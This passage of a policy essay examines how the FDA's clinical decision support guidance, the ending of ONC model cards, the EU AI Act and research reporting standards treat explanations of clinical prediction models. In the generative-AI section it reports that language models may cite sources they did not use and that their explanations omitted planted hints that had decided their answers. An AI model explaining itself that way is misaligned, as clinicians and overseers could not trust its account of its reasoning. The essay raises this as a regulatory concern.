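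An opaque model can satisfy the FDA's recommendations. The agency asks for a summary of the model's general approach and gives "AI/ML techniques" as one possible entry. The summary "could include" the model's logic, and the same recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software. The agency mainly wants doctors to be able to judge whether the data resemble their own patients and how well the model performed in clinical studies.

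One of the FDA's examples comes closer to requiring an account of the calculation. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly states its purpose and users. It still fails the independent-review criterion because doctors can't tell which information it considers, whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. The FDA lists these failings together, so it is unclear whether failing to identify the key variables would be enough on its own to lose the exemption.

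A developer could fill that gap with a list of SHAP values, and the FDA does not say how to check whether the list is a reliable guide to the model. An explanation card would warn the doctor when the list is unreliable, as with age in the angina example, but the guidance doesn't call for one. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users understand what they see.

The guidance covers treatment effects in most detail for software that ranks treatments. In another example, a program ranks chemotherapy drugs by the outcomes reported in clinical studies. The FDA recommends giving the doctor the full study reports and a summary of each study's strength, including whether it was randomised and what it compared the drug with. A doctor can use those facts to judge whether the drug would help. The FDA makes no similar recommendation for programs that predict risk, even though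 doctors use predicted risks to choose treatments.

### Urgent decisions

Software for urgent decisions does not meet the FDA's requirement that a doctor be able to independently review the basis for its advice, because the agency thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act because no alarm sounded, and the FDA expects both errors to become more common when time is short. It therefore considers a program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm to be a medical device.

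In its 2022 guidance, the FDA put this limit under the recommendations criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that moving it did not change the agency's overall approach. Covington also points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions are "time critical", though the examples give some idea. The FDA intends to regulate software that predicts death in hospital from nearly live measurements and prompts doctors to escalate care at once, but not software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help plan the operation.

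Whether a doctor can check a prediction depends on the model as well as the time available. A doctor can add up a points score in under a minute during an emergency, but nobody could follow a large neural network's calculation even in a month. The time limit makes more sense as a way to choose which software the FDA should examine before doctors use it, because doctors may not have time to get a second opinion on a mistaken sepsis alarm, as they would with a mistaken estimate of ten-year risk.

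### A cardiovascular risk score

The FDA's treatment of one risk score shows what the agency does and doesn't require of a model's inputs. The score predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a hormone the heart releases when under strain.

| Version of the software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| The four inputs, predicting future events | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
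| The same, plus genetic variants with no established relevance | A device under FDA oversight |
| The same four inputs, predicting an event in the next 24 hours | A device under FDA oversight |

The first version doesn't strictly meet the recommendations criterion, because it gives one specific output instead of a set of options. The FDA says it will overlook this when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, so the developer must still give doctors enough information to review the output independently.

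BNP is a marker that rises because the heart is already under strain, and the FDA accepts it alongside smoking and blood pressure, which are causes. A genetic variant is arguably a better candidate for a cause than BNP, since heart disease cannot change the genes a person was born with. But the FDA objects to variants whose relevance nobody has established. The FDA is asking for accepted evidence that an input is informative, and an association can provide it. The example therefore does not support the view that clinical models should contain only causal variables.

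The 24-hour version could have the same inputs as the first and an equally simple formula, and differ only in its use. This fits the conclusion from the pneumonia models that the same prediction can be safe for one decision and dangerous for another. However, the FDA bases its distinction on urgency, not on whether the prediction will decide who gets treatment.

Using inputs of established relevance is also a weak safeguard, because a familiar input can still have a misleading weight, as asthma did in the pneumonia models. A relevant input is not necessarily worth changing, either. A large weight for BNP, for example, would be no reason to think that lowering BNP would prevent a heart attack.

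### Software that writes its own reasons

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024, and generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. The January 2026 guidance has no separate rules for generative AI devices, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. Developers of language-model products therefore have to work from the general criteria.

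A language model could do some of the tasks in the FDA's examples. One program suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. Another turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The FDA would not regulate either program if a professional reviews and finalises the output and the software meets the other criteria. It would regulate the second if the program analysed the image itself, or if nobody could verify that its information came from accepted sources.

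The word "basis" can mean either the reason a program gave its answer or the reason a doctor might accept it. For a program that matches patients to a guideline, the guideline is both. A language model can cite a guideline that supports its answer without having used it. Similarly, in the experiment with planted hints, models' explanations often left out the hint that had decided their answer. A doctor who reads such an explanation can judge whether the stated reasons support the diagnosis, but cannot tell whether they led to it.

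Most of the FDA's recommendations concern whether the doctor can judge the advice on its merits. If that is the test, an explanation that misdescribes the model could pass as long as it is medically sound. This test is reasonable when the doctor can work out the diagnosis independently, but much less so in a rare disease. A company that builds its product on another firm's language model may also be unable to describe the training data, because it may not know what they were.

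### Transparency principles and the end of the American model card

Products that do need FDA review have their own guidance on transparency. In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator MHRA define transparency as how well a developer communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They define explainability separately, as how well a person can understand an explanation of that logic.

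The three agencies organise their principles around who needs information, why they need it, what it should cover, and where, when and how to provide it. Developers should describe how the device fits into a doctor's work, its benefits and risks, and known gaps in the data, and should give important warnings when users need them. The principles are voluntary. The agencies consider an explanation of how the device calculates its output useful when a developer has one, but the principles don't make it a condition of selling the device.

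Hospitals also get predictions from their record systems. More than 96% of American hospitals use record software certified under a federal programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, the programme has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, a collection often called a model card. The attributes include who built and paid for the tool, what it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. They also include uses for which the tool is unsuitable, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

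ONC is now abolishing the model-card requirement. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October. The requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools both end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model-card requirement.

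Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's reasons for proposing to remove the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some argued that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety.

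The commenters have the better argument. A description of training data is of little use to a doctor treating a patient, but it is useful to a committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis model, and the committee could later check the model's performance against the developer's figures. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the seller offers.

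Nonalgorithmic goes slightly too far in also arguing that the rule against discrimination is the only federal protection left for tools outside the FDA's device review. Decision support that relies on the FDA exemption must still let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, and the FDA recommends disclosing much of what was on the card. But the developer decides whether its own product qualifies for the exemption, and the FDA does not examine the disclosure before doctors start using the software.

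### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require more from developers, though its main provisions don't apply yet. It counts a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers the vast majority of such devices, including most decision support, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Developers will have to comply with both the AI Act and the device regulations.

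Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover its purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. Developers must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A hospital could therefore interpret a predicted risk of 30%, in the Act's sense, by knowing that about 30 of every 100 such patients had the disease, without knowing how the model arrived at the number.

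Article 14 requires the people overseeing a system to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it, and to stay aware of automation bias. The FDA responds to the same bias by reviewing software for urgent decisions itself, while the European approach depends more on the person overseeing the system. The experiment in which explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model gives some reason to doubt that human oversight is enough.

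The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these two articles but did not change their wording.

| Provision | Systems covered | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
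| Article 86 | Most of the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |

The date for devices had been August 2027. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Many existing products will be exempt for longer, because a company that has sold at least one unit of a product before the rules apply can keep selling it without meeting them until the company significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter a great deal in countries where public bodies run the hospitals.

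The requirements for devices may also shrink before they take effect. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit many of the obligations, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law already provides equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Taylor Wessing describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make the device regulations the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move devices out of the Act's direct requirements, as was done for machinery, but the final text kept them in.

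*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient given low priority by a triage system might qualify, but one whose doctor used an AI device to diagnose cancer generally would not.

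It is doubtful whether patients can use the right to an explanation yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a hospital could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

The Article 86 right also applies only where other European law doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc's commentary on the article takes this to mean mainly the right to an explanation under data-protection law. That right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not cover a doctor who weighs a prediction alongside other considerations. Where it applies, the EU's Court of Justice indicated in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it could be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have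 changed the result. Such an explanation is useful for finding errors in the data, but a patient could mistake it for advice on how to reduce the risk.

### Two standards for researchers

Reporting standards list what researchers should include when they publish a model. Journals can require them, but they are not law. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is broader. Its 30 recommendations cover the design, testing and use of medical AI under six principles, including explainability.

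TRIPOD+AI has no item that calls for a post hoc explanation. Researchers should give enough detail for other people to calculate predictions for new patients and test the model, by publishing a formula, sharing code or providing access to the software. They should also say how they chose the inputs and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. A points score and a neural network can both meet these requirements, even though outsiders who can run the network still can't follow its calculation.

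FUTURE-AI recommends that developers first ask users and medical experts whether the tool needs to provide explanations, and if so, for what purpose. Developers should then evaluate the explanations, both with measurements and with the people who will use them, to check whether any are clinically incoherent, change with small changes in the data, or make users too confident. Lipton recommends much the same. Developers who followed this advice would have to run experiments like those in the previous section before claiming that SHAP helps doctors.

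TRIPOD+AI is better on treatment because it says researchers should report, where relevant, which treatments patients received and how they handled those treatments in the analysis. For QRISK3, this would alert readers that some people started statins during follow-up. The standard doesn't require researchers to estimate what would happen without treatment.

The two standards work best together. A study could follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly and still include a misleading SHAP plot, since the checklist doesn't cover the quality of the plot. Applying FUTURE-AI would catch the problem, but its recommendations are general and leave developers much more freedom in how to meet them.

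| Rule or standard | How the model reached the prediction | What happened to similar patients | What treatment would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Inputs and, in one example, key variables | Data and validation results | Study evidence if the software ranks treatments, otherwise nothing |
| Joint transparency principles | When available | Data gaps and performance | Nothing |
| ONC model card, until 28 December 2026 | Some of the inputs | Training data and performance | Nothing |
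| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Where applicable | Accuracy, including for particular groups | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role in the decision | Nothing | Nothing |
| TRIPOD+AI | The full model, or access to it | Data and performance, including subgroups | Treatments received and how the analysis handled them |
| FUTURE-AI | If users need it, with tests of the explanation | Data and performance | Nothing specific |

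### The case that the rules ask too little

The last column is the weakest, and the pneumonia model is an example of why this matters. Suppose a company sold that model to help doctors decide which patients to treat at home, and the FDA did not regard the decision as urgent. The label could state the model's purpose and inputs, describe the patients and report a good AUC. For each patient it could name the variables that influenced the prediction, including asthma. Every statement on the label would be true, and the company would have followed the FDA's recommendations.

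A careful doctor might notice that asthma had lowered the predicted risk, but the label would not have to mention the intensive care that probably explained it. Regulators could require developers to state what care a predicted risk assumes. For the pneumonia model, this sentence would be enough: "These risks are for patients who received the hospital's usual care, which for asthma often included intensive care." Developers would need some knowledge of how hospitals treat patients to write it, but they would not need a causal diagram.

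The American exemption excuses software from FDA review on the theory that doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. The experiment with the biased model also gives reason to doubt this theory. However, its explanations were coloured patches on X-rays, which the exemption doesn't cover, and a good label might work better.

The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A patient told only that an AI system "supported" the triage nurse cannot do that. They would need to know which facts about them the system used, so they could point out errors, and roughly how much those facts mattered.

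### The case for asking for evidence

Defenders of the present rules can reply that regulators should ask for what they can check. An inspector can compare predicted with observed risks in new patients, but nobody can confirm from the same records that each input is a cause. A rule that allowed only proven causes would remove BNP from the cardiovascular score and creatinine from the kidney model. The weights would be easier to interpret, but patients would get worse predictions.

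Requiring an explanation of every prediction could also encourage developers to add one without checking that it works. Something similar has already happened in research on sepsis models, where explanations are more common than calibration checks. Requiring a calibration check in each hospital would have revealed the error at the military hospital, whereas requiring a SHAP plot would have produced one with creatinine at the top, as doctors would expect.

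Nonalgorithmic describes a case in which checking results was informative and nobody had to interpret the software. Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This shows how much depended on the human review. It doesn't prove that the AI was wrong each time, because a system may be designed to pass doubtful requests to a person.

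I find the case for evidence a convincing argument against requiring causal inputs or an explanation for every prediction, but a much weaker defence of the current rules, because they often don't secure that evidence. The review of 1,357 cleared devices found only three that researchers had assessed on outcomes that matter to patients, and exempt software does not go through clearance. ONC justified dropping the model card partly by saying that safety is the FDA's job. But the FDA leaves the checking of exempt risk scores to doctors, who from 28 December may have only the developer's own label to go on.
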